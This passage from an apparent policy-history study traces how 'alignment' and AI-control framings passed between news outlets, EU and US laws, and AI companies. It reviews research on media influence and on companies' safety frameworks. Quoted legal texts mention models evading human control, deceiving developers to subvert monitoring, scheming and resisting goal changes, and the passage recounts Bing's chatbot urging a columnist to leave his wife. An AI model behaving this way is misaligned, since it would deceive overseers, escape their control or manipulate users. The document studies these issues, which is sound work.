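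Here journalists clearly took the wording from governments. A few days earlier, in October, The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, had likewise quoted another British government paper, in which the government said it could not rule out an existential threat from future systems "if misaligned or inadequately controlled". Reporters also took their account of the G7 code from officials. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* repeated the code's warning about models that copy themselves and called such scenarios "science fiction-like".

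Meyer did not explain what alignment meant, and the glossaries disagreed about it. The declaration thus exposed many people to the word without giving it a meaning. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), a Cambridge researcher who otherwise welcomed the agreement, made a similar complaint about the science in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, writing that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined".

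People who paraphrased the sentence tended to change it in ways that suited them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, a set of comments for journalists, Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI wrote of bringing AI into alignment "with human values", restoring the word "values", which the diplomats had left out. The British politician Julia Lopez told constituents about "unintended issues of control of frontier AI", without mentioning alignment. A later House of Lords Library briefing quoted the original sentence in full, as part of Britain's non-statutory position on loss of control.

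These examples also show how easily a researcher could get the direction of influence wrong. "Alignment with human intent" appeared in Fortune on 1 November and in the AI Act on 6 December, but both uses trace to an older common source. Someone who didn't know that source might conclude from the dates and the matching wording that the phrase had passed from the magazine into the law.

### Recitals, articles and an annex

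An EU regulation begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the articles that follow. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals have no binding force of their own and cannot justify departing from an article. So no authority can use Recital 110 alone to fine a company for failing to align a model with human intent.

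The articles do not create such a duty either. In AGORA's online copy of the *EU AI Act*, the long list of definitions in Article 3 includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", "serious incident" and "deep fake", but not alignment. The law requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and to assess and reduce the risks. Recital 110 helps an official argue that loss of control is one of those risks, so the phrase matters a little as a guide to what a binding article covers.

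Alignment does appear in a binding part of the law, in a quite different sense. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI, which is as binding as an article, says this must include, where applicable, a description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". This wording is older than Recital 110. It was already in the paper that the Council of the EU circulated on 28 November, with an example: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used to train models on its contractors' rankings.

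In Annex XI of the EU AI Act, alignment is something developers do to a model during training, while in Recital 110 it is something whose absence could lead to disaster. The Act does not connect the two, so a company can satisfy the annex by describing its training accurately, even if the model does not do what anyone intends.

The annex is the best evidence that the control framing entered European law. Its drafters, or whoever advised them, had most likely been reading technical papers. The annex resembles CNET's definition, which was published at least two months earlier, but the idea they share is adjustment in training, which engineers had called alignment since before ChatGPT. The drafters' example was also a technical term that CNET's entry did not contain.

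Recital 110 also mentions "the potential to remove guardrails". This passage seems the most likely to contain press language, because "guardrails" was common in news reports about jailbreaks. But the word was also common in official speech, so its use here cannot show who borrowed from whom. Dowden had used it at the United Nations, and the British discussion paper defined guardrails as "pre-defined safety constraints or boundaries".

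"Extraction" has a clearer history. The European Commission's draft of 6 December refers to "reproductions and extractions" of protected works for text and data mining. The drafters took this phrase from a 2019 EU copyright directive, not from critics of the AI industry or from security reports. In the draft, the AI developer does the extracting and the law sets conditions for it, which is close to how the critics used the word and nearly the opposite of its meaning in security reports.

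### American orders and bills

American policymakers described the same dangers mostly without the word "alignment". On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It set reporting rules for "dual-use foundation models", powerful general models that could threaten national security or public safety. A model could qualify, for example, by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, or by making it much easier for people without expertise to build weapons. The order also warned that when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, others may remove its safeguards. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

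California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to report safety incidents. These included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"; the theft, escape or malicious use of a model's weights; and the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls".

The first of these takes the user's request as the standard, while most glossaries avoided specifying one. A jailbroken chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is doing what its user asked, so the bill would have had to treat it as a failure of controls or as unauthorised use, rather than as autonomous misbehaviour. Axios, which had defined alignment the previous November by the goals of "the people building AI", would have classified the chatbot differently.

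New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its definition of a safety incident repeated word for word SB 1047's phrase about behaviour "other than at the request of a user", and most of the rest of SB 1047's list. This is a stronger case of text reuse than any between a newspaper and a law. The obvious explanation is that the New York drafters worked from the Californian bill even though it had failed.

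California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". They must also report a model that, outside a test, deceives them to "subvert the controls or monitoring", if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 names both the developer and the user, which makes its wording more complete than SB 1047's, but it doesn't explain what happens when the two want different things. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The amended version was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

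US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have required the Department of Energy to test advanced systems for risks including loss of control and "scheming behavior". The latter term comes from safety research, where it means a model hiding its aims from the people in charge of it, and was not widely known to the public.

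The word "alignment", which disappeared at Bletchley, returned in Europe's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. It describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and gives "misalignment with human intent or values" as one possible cause. It also lists power-seeking, deception and resistance to having one's goals changed, and developers who follow it must make their safeguards withstand jailbreaking.

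| Document | Loss of control | Misuse | Weakened safeguards | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | "evasion of human control or oversight" | Weapons within reach of non-experts; cyberattacks | "removal of safeguards" | No definition |
| SB 1047, 2024 | "behavior other than at the request of a user" | "malicious use" | "critical failure" of controls | No definition |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | As in SB 1047 | As in SB 1047 | As in SB 1047 | No definition |
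| SB 53, 2025 | "evading the control" of developer or user | "expert-level assistance" with weapons | Unauthorised changes to weights; models that subvert monitoring | No definition |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | "adversarial removal of guardrails" | "misalignment with human intent or values", undefined |

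The American texts are further from the control framing than CNET's glossary was, and closer to the catastrophe framing. SB 1047 set its threshold at mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and SB 53 at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But the American drafters described what a machine might do, whereas TIME had explained the danger by the goals a machine might have. The drafters focused on actions because a court can decide whether a model copied its own weights to another server. It would have great difficulty deciding whether the model's goals matched human values, and a company could argue for years about what that question meant.

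This also limits how much any definition of alignment could have affected these laws. If a bill doesn't rely on the concept, its drafters didn't need a definition of it from the press or anyone else.

### Experts, companies, standards and older laws

The specialist language most likely came from expert advisers. GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, drew on more than 50 experts for its paper on future AI risks. In Europe, Parliament's text of June 2023 would have required foundation models to have appropriate levels of "corrigibility", an alignment research term for how readily a system lets people correct it or switch it off. A legislator is unlikely to have picked up the term from a newspaper. Negotiators later dropped it. Independent experts wrote the 2025 code, with Bengio among the chairs of the working groups, which helps to explain why it is the text most like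 a research paper. In California, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 drew on their report.

Companies lobbied hard, but mostly over their legal obligations rather than how the laws described AI's dangers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the rules for foundation models as among the "most contentious and heavily lobbied topics" of the final negotiations. The dispute that Taylor Wessing recounts was about whether companies would have binding obligations at all, and how they might prove they had met them. In California, an August 2024 amendment to SB 1047, which followed criticism from Anthropic and others, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against disaster with a duty to take "reasonable care". The change was legally important for companies, but it left the bill's description of what a dangerous model might do largely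 as it was.

Companies may have had more influence over the list of dangers in Recital 110, because it derives from a set of commitments they negotiated with the White House. The published text doesn't show who wrote which line, but companies had accepted much of this wording five months before it entered the AI Act. Tired negotiators would have found it easy to agree on a risk list that the industry had already signed, though that list did not include the alignment phrase.

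Some of the vocabulary also came from security standards. SB 1047 defined an "advanced persistent threat" as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources", words that match a long-standing NIST definition. Phrases such as "unauthorized access" and "exfiltration" also come from security standards. Such terms suit officials who need language that engineers and courts already recognise. Their origin may also explain why the American texts treat a weakened safeguard as a breach, much as NIST's glossary treats a jailbreak as an attack.

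The longest matches are with older laws and drafts. New York copied California, and Recital 110 combined two international texts. Drafters also reused numbers. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and the Council of the EU paper of 28 November used the same figure for systemic risk. Eight days later, the European Commission draft had lowered it to 10²⁵, where it stayed. Drafters generally copy because an existing text has survived negotiation and because judges may give the same words the same meaning.

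The evidence that this wording came from the press is weak compared with the evidence for these sources. None of the definitions of loss of control in these documents repeats a distinctive phrase from a news glossary. The British discussion paper's footnotes cite news outlets for facts: Wired for the cost of training GPT-4, the Financial Times for a chip shortage, and MIT Technology Review for the withdrawal of a Meta model. The paper cites researchers for the ideas about misaligned goals, and its glossary entry on alignment has no citation.

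Newspapers may still have influenced these laws without supplying any of their wording. Ministers who had seen a year of headlines about extinction were perhaps more willing to hold a summit, and senators more willing to write a bill. This would be agenda-setting.

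## What is known about media influence on policymakers

Few researchers have measured how news coverage, or any other outside message, affects what policymakers say about AI. Most of their data predate ChatGPT or come from a single country, and none of their studies is about the word "alignment". The studies are better evidence of agenda-setting than of definitions changing minds or ending up in laws.

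### Three years of tweets and articles

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether members of the US Congress followed or led the public and the press in talking about AI. The data, from January 2017 to December 2019, consist of about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mention "artificial intelligence".

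Schiff looked for three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, and the competition frame presents it as a contest that the United States could lose, mainly to China. The ethics frame covers bias, inequality, accountability, human rights and safety, so it would probably have included messages about alignment. A message counted as using a frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's list, and it could count under all three. This is reasonable for tweets but crude for newspaper articles, which are long enough to include a listed word in passing. The average Times article counted under more than two of the three frames, so in the newspaper Schiff was probably counting topics more than frames.

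The next step was to compare weekly totals. Two totals that both grow over three years will look related even if they have nothing to do with each other. Schiff therefore used a method called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which allows for the part of a series that its own recent past can predict. For Congress and the Times, the model is roughly

Cₜ = a + bNₜ + eₜ

Here Cₜ is the number of tweets about AI from Congress in week t, and Nₜ is the number of Times articles about AI in the same week. The ARIMA part of the model describes the remainder, eₜ. If b is positive, Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the Times published more about it.

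Schiff fitted this model to each pair of groups in both directions. The table shows how much the second group's weekly messages increased, relative to its average, when the first group's rose by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| First group → second group | All AI messages | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
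| Public → Congress | 22.4%* | 13.1% | 20.2%* | 3.7% |
| New York Times → Congress | 13.1%* | 13.6% | 18.0%* | 3.7% |
| Congress → New York Times | 8.5%* | 6.1% | 9.0%* | 1.2% |
| Congress → public | 2.4%* | 2.8% | 1.7%* | 1.4% |
| Public → New York Times | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.7% | −2.0% |
| New York Times → public | −0.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% | −0.9% |

The public seems to have led Congress, and the Times seems to have had a smaller influence. The 13.1 per cent increase associated with the Times amounts to only 0.87 more tweets a week from all of Congress. "The public" here means people who used #AI in their tweets, who are not representative of the country.

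A more serious problem is that the model compares totals from the same week, so it can't show who spoke first. The Times and Congress each predict the other, as they would if both were reacting to the same events. Schiff acknowledges this and adds a second method, vector autoregression, which predicts each group's total from all three groups' totals in the previous two weeks. With this method, the public still had an effect on Congress, accounting for 9 or 10 per cent of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI. The effect of the Times was borderline, with a margin of error that included zero. None of the other studies tests the press's influence on national legislators as directly.

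Schiff found no significant influence for the ethics frame and suggests that policymakers may listen only when people discuss AI's economic side. The evidence for this is weaker than the significance tests alone suggest. The association between the Times and Congress was about as large for ethics (13.6 per cent) as for AI in general (13.1 per cent), though the ethics result narrowly missed significance. Congress sent only about 400 tweets with the ethics frame in three years, so an effect of that size would have been hard to confirm.

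Over the same period, the share of Congress's tweets about AI that used the ethics frame rose from almost zero to about half, while the share of the public's tweets that used it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to about 8. Members of Congress evidently learned to talk about AI ethics from somebody other than the people tweeting #AI. They may have learned from the Times, where the share of AI articles using the ethics frame rose from about 70 to more than 90 per cent, or from researchers, campaigners or congressional staff.

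### Emails to state legislators

An experiment avoids the problem of timing because the researcher decides who receives a message. In late 2021, Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, also of Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

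Some of the emails told a story, such as how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. A control email only described the think tank and linked to its website. The stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the control, and the expert information raised it by about as much.

"Engagement" meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, clicking to register for the webinar, or attending it. A legislator, or an aide reading the legislator's email, could count as engaged after opening one link. Engagement did not include voting or drafting legislation, and Schiff and Schiff did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. The 30 per cent increase is also relative, so if ten in every hundred people who got the control email had clicked on something, the increase would bring that to thirteen. Some of the increase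 may have come from the difference in links, since a think tank's home page is less tempting to click on than a story about a wrongful arrest.

Legislators of both parties engaged with emails about social and ethical matters as much as with emails about economics and geopolitics. This is evidence against the suggestion that policymakers listen only to economic arguments. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage, so newcomers to the subject may be the most receptive. Those in well-resourced legislatures also engaged more, perhaps because they had staff to read the emails.

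The experiment makes it more believable that a well-told news story could interest a legislator in AI. But it gives no particular reason to think that the choice of definition matters, because two very different kinds of message had nearly the same effect. The experiment also relied on emailed invitations, which readers of a glossary entry would not receive.

### Opinion pieces in Sweden and articles about Brussels

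In Sweden, academics have written more newspaper opinion pieces about AI than any other group. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people in industry co-wrote the other four.

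The researchers divided the pieces among three readers, who judged that the main argument concerned a short-term risk in 31 pieces, a long-term or existential risk in 11, and no risk in 32. Pieces about short-term risk increased most after ChatGPT's release. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. The authors who did were mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four of the pieces. Most of the politicians' pieces did not argue about risk. The breakdown by author doesn't quite add up, as it classifies only 12 pieces by politicians.

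Bruinsma and colleagues call these findings preliminary and conclude that an academic elite is steering the debate. That is true of the opinion pages, but the researchers did not trace the arguments into parliament. Swedish politicians may have said little because the European Union was writing the law, or because they preferred to speak elsewhere. The findings do show how an expert's own account of AI can reach politicians through a newspaper without a reporter defining anything. One of the researchers had co-written a piece in the sample arguing that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, but a colleague coded that piece.

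Tolepbergen's master's thesis, *European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Jagiellonian University, 2023), compared 18 European Commission texts with 53 articles about AI regulation. The articles came from the Financial Times, Politico, the Economist and Reuters, which Brussels decision-makers had named in a poll as the most influential outlets. Tolepbergen coded each text for Entman's four functions of a frame, then used cluster analysis, which groups similar items statistically, to find recurring combinations.

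The Commission's texts fell into three groups, all of which supported regulation and described AI's benefits. The largest group, with eight texts, did not present AI's risks as part of the problem. The articles fell into four groups, and most of them stressed unintended harm and the speed of technical change. In two groups, which contained 31 of the 53 articles, journalists accepted that regulation might be needed but warned the Commission not to rush. Big technology companies such as Google and Amazon appeared among the causes of the problem in some articles but in none of the Commission's texts.

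In the thesis, Tolepbergen tested whether the press copied the Commission and concluded that it mostly didn't. The thesis can't show whether the Commission copied the press, because it pools texts from about five years instead of ordering them by date. Still, the Commission described AI quite differently from the newspapers its officials said they relied on, which is some evidence that reading those newspapers did not lead officials to adopt their frames. Tolepbergen's lists of characteristic vocabulary include "human control" and "European values" for the Commission and "black box" for the newspapers, but "alignment" is on neither list. One person did all the coding, so the groups depend heavily on that person's judgement.

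### Hearings and speeches since ChatGPT

Studies published in 2026 have begun to cover the period when reporters were explaining alignment. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six AI hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve American values.

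Leach argues that senators often dropped the caveats. In the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. In the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal was plausibly repeating Altman's hope as fact, although he could have read the same promise in a newspaper.

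Some of Leach's other examples are out of chronological order. Leach quotes an executive of the chip company Nvidia, who said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who used "the same metaphor". But Booker spoke in the first hearing and the executive in the third. The metaphor is also a cliché that either could have picked up anywhere, so the example fails the tests of both timing and distinctive wording. Without a comparison with news coverage, the study also can't separate the industry's influence from the press's.

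The hearings show that senators had little need for reporters to explain AI to them. They could question Altman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, were witnesses at the second hearing, where Blumenthal said that some experts had called for a pause. News companies also had direct access to senators. The witnesses at a hearing on the future of journalism included the head of the magazine publisher Condé Nast and the heads of two media trade associations. A news company can therefore influence AI policy by lobbying for its own interests, whatever its journalists write about alignment.

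Company leaders had similar access in Britain. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May 2023. They discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced the summit in June, and his government refocused its AI taskforce on safety. Newspapers were publishing many warnings about extinction at the time and may also have influenced the government, but the meeting is a more direct explanation for its change of direction.

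*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used a language model to find and classify speeches about AI and work among 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 per cent were for investment or wider use of AI, 22 per cent for regulation or restriction, 21 per cent for training and 2 per cent for compensating people who lose out. Radical-left parties were the most inclined to restrict AI, while conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly wanted to promote it. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after controlling for party family, country and year.

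Chueri and Törnberg found that members of the same parliament described AI differently depending on their party and whether it was in power, even though they had much the same national press. Politicians seem to fit a new technology into views they already hold, which leaves less room for a newspaper's definition to influence them. However, the study did not measure news coverage, and the speeches don't show whether socialists and conservatives read different newspapers.

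Party may matter less on the more speculative dangers. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to find and score public statements by every member of Congress. Few members had said anything that took artificial general intelligence seriously, and those who had were not concentrated in either party, though the paper warns that its method is noisy. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Rep. Min's office reposted, describes an April 2026 House subcommittee roundtable on AI that turned "toward the existential". One member, John McGuire, feared that an AI system might prevent American forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral. Whether an AI system should follow its user or a moral standard is a question about alignment, whether or not the members called it that.

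### Whether extinction displaced present harms

If framing alignment as a defence against catastrophe did affect policy, one likely effect was less effort on harms already occurring. Critics often made this charge in 2023. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such a trade-off in individuals, but one could still occur in government, where legislatures have limited time and ministries have limited staff.

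In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. According to this argument, it does so by attracting investment to AI, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, helping companies turn public debate towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones.

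Swoboda and colleagues reply that the evidence for these effects is poor. They argue that ChatGPT is a better explanation for the investment, and that executives have long been influential in other industries, usually by playing risks down. They note that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic harm. Google searches about AI ethics held steady or rose, and organisations working on present harms continued to receive funding. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

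These observations make a large diversion of effort unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI, so work on present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without the warnings of extinction. The Californian example is also out of date, since Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

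The best answer to Swoboda and colleagues is that officials can sincerely care about discrimination and still neglect it if the bodies that advise them study something else. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical harms that influential international initiatives focus on. At Bletchley Park, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one dealt with effects on society.

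Swoboda and colleagues say that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than the loss of local habitats. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a chatbot's bias can affect users in a hundred countries. But talk of extinction did not necessarily cause the gap between research and official agendas, since governments might have neglected such harms anyway, as they often did before 2023.

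The gap also seems to depend on the level of government. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by AI committees in American states with research on how people interact with computers. Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm were mentioned in 13 per cent of the committee reports, compared with 57 per cent of the research papers. Misinformation appeared in 44 per cent of the reports and 46 per cent of the papers, and the committees also wrote about bias, over-reliance and transparency. Many state legislatures have few expert staff and no access to the heads of AI companies, so their members probably depend on the news more than national leaders do. If press accounts of alignment as a defence against extinction had strongly influenced lawmakers, the effect would probably appear in these reports, but most of them don't mention dangers on that scale.

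## How AI companies described their safety work

OpenAI used the word "alignment" to describe a commercial product ten months before it released ChatGPT. In its announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published on 27 January 2022, it told customers that models like GPT-3 "aren't aligned with their users" and that it was replacing them with models that followed instructions better. The company called this the first application of its alignment research to its product.

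OpenAI had described alignment as a matter of control before newspapers published their glossaries in 2023, so it did not get that framing from them. News coverage could still have influenced what companies wrote later, particularly after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in February 2023 and OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive that November.

### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. The OpenAI researcher Jan Leike gave an example in Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), a newsletter published on the day of the announcement. A user who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

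Kahn defined the alignment problem as the difficulty of making sure that an AI system "does what humans want it to do". OpenAI had written about "users", so Kahn's definition was vaguer, but it otherwise kept the company's meaning. (OpenAI's page was last updated in March 2023, so its first readers may have seen slightly different words.) Kahn had interviewed Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the definition clearly went from the company to the reporter within hours.

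In its own announcement, OpenAI was more candid about whose preferences counted. It wrote that when a model produces text that disproportionately affects a minority group, that group's preferences should have more weight than the average labeller's, but it had not yet built a way to do this.

OpenAI addressed researchers in *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022). The post began with both human values and human intent, and warned that unaligned AI could pose "substantial risks to humanity". The plan was narrower. OpenAI would engineer a "training signal", the feedback that determines which behaviour a model learns to repeat, and eventually have AI systems do most of the alignment research. The company mentioned the problem of "deciding to whom these systems should be aligned" but said it would not discuss it there. It also conceded that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated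 to the training signal.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) was largely a recruitment notice for machine-learning researchers. The company wanted to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us", and promised the new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and that aligning it was "fundamentally a machine learning problem". In Entman's terms, the problem came from the catastrophe framing and the remedy from the control framing. This combination fits poorly with the theory that technical definitions make AI seem less dangerous, because OpenAI proposed an engineering solution to a danger it described as enormous. OpenAI left bias, disinformation and job losses to other teams.

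News outlets simplified OpenAI's description of its alignment work in different ways. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted OpenAI's question about making AI follow "human intent", but introduced the team's task as aligning superintelligence with "humanity's best interests", a much more demanding standard. The headline of Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI forms team to control future AI ‘superintelligence’* (2023) described the task only as control.

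### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, explained its position to a general audience in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). The essay applied different standards to present and future failures. It described toxicity, bias and dishonesty as ways in which AI could diverge from what its "creators intend", a standard that belongs to the control framing. It described the "technical alignment problem" as the possibility that a system more competent than human experts might pursue goals that "conflict with our best interests", a standard that belongs to the catastrophe framing. The essay also described training methods that made models "generally aligned with human values".

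Anthropic also said that it didn't know how hard the problem was. In its optimistic scenario, existing training methods were largely sufficient. In its pessimistic scenario, people could never control a system more intelligent than themselves and so should not build one. CNET's glossary, which defined alignment as tweaking, gave readers no reason to consider the pessimistic scenario.

Anthropic said it was publishing the essay because more people had become aware of progress in AI. News coverage had surely contributed to that awareness, so it may have helped prompt the essay. But the essay's definition doesn't resemble any in the glossaries, and Anthropic had been working on the problem before the glossaries appeared.

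Researchers at DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in April 2023, published two quite different accounts of alignment within about a month. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) asked whose values AI should follow and how people should select them. It reported an experiment with an online game in which players gathered wood, some from dense forest and some from sparse, with an AI assistant's help. Participants who didn't know which kind of forest they would get consistently preferred an assistant that helped the worst-off players. Those who did know were more likely to choose whichever rule benefited them. The experiment followed up a suggestion Gabriel made in 2020, so this values framing also predates the news coverage.

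In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, published in May, Shevlane (2023) used "alignment" to mean how prone a model is to use its abilities to cause harm. Shevlane wrote that alignment tests should confirm that a model "behaves as intended" in a very wide range of situations. The post summarised a paper Shevlane had written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, and focused on extreme risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. The two posts dealt with different problems, so they do not show that the company changed its mind.

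### Bing's chatbot and complaints about ChatGPT

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. A week later the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it was in love with him and that he should leave his wife. Mollman (2023) reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* that Roose felt "deeply unsettled".

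Microsoft published its explanation the next day, 15 February, a day before Roose's column came out. The company probably knew about the column in advance. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, spoke to Roose that Wednesday, and Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions". Other users had also been posting odd replies from the chatbot.

Microsoft did not use the word "alignment" in that post. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could give answers that were not "in line with our designed tone". Microsoft's explanation was that long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Scott told Roose that the further a user teased the chatbot "down a hallucinatory path", the further it got from reality. These explanations put some responsibility on the user, as OpenAI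 later did when it accused the Times of manipulating prompts.

Microsoft changed its Bing chatbot quickly. Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023), an Associated Press report of 22 February, said that the company had made the fixes less than a week earlier. By April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a guide to its precautions, called the problem "conversational drift" and described a remedy, a limit on the number of exchanges in each chat. The coverage very likely hurried the fixes, but Microsoft did not take its vocabulary from the reporters. Mollman had written that the chatbot "sounded unhinged", and Microsoft's term was much calmer.

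In its April guide, Microsoft wrote that hidden instructions, which it called the "metaprompt", helped to align the chatbot's behaviour with "Microsoft AI Principles and user expectations". This is the control framing with both the company and the user named, but Microsoft did not indicate what happens when they disagree. Its only example of an instruction was to reply in the user's language, which hardly anyone would object to.

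OpenAI's response to its own critics that week is a stronger case of outside influence. Bass (2023) wrote in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone that its maker just publicly promised* that the company was responding to reports of bias, inaccuracy and inappropriate behaviour. Right-wing commentators had been calling the chatbot "WokeGPT". On 16 February, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), which took up the subject the company had declined to discuss in August. It proposed letting users "define your AI's values, within broad bounds", and seeking public input on those bounds. In May, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in gathering that input.

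OpenAI therefore shifted its emphasis towards the values framing after a wave of complaints, many of which appeared in the news. But there are two reasons not to credit the press with the new wording. OpenAI attributed the complaints to outputs that users had shared, so it may have been responding more to social media than to newspapers. It had also raised the problem of whose values to follow in both of its 2022 posts, so the complaints only changed how much attention it gave the problem. The change was limited to some documents, and five months later OpenAI used "human intent" as the standard again when recruiting for Superalignment.

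### The first safety frameworks and the board crisis

From September 2023, the leading companies published frameworks stating what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out safety levels modelled loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stricter precautions than the last, and the company committed to pausing if its models' abilities outstripped them. The policy distinguished deliberate misuse from the danger that autonomous models might act "contrary to the intent of their designers or users". Few news definitions were as specific about whose intent they meant.

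In the policy, Anthropic used "guardrails" to mean the rules it set for itself, whereas reporters usually meant restrictions on a chatbot. Anthropic treated jailbreaks as a security matter and planned to set a maximum time for responding to them.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. The following May, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version, which likewise set levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm.

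All three companies treated alignment as separate from their safety frameworks. Anthropic listed "alignment with human values" among the work its policy complemented, OpenAI had a Superalignment team, and Dragan and colleagues at Google DeepMind referred to research that trains models to follow "human values and societal goals". The frameworks mainly cover what a model could do, which a company can test more easily than its goals. American legislators later took much the same approach in their bills, but set lower thresholds for harm than Anthropic, which defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

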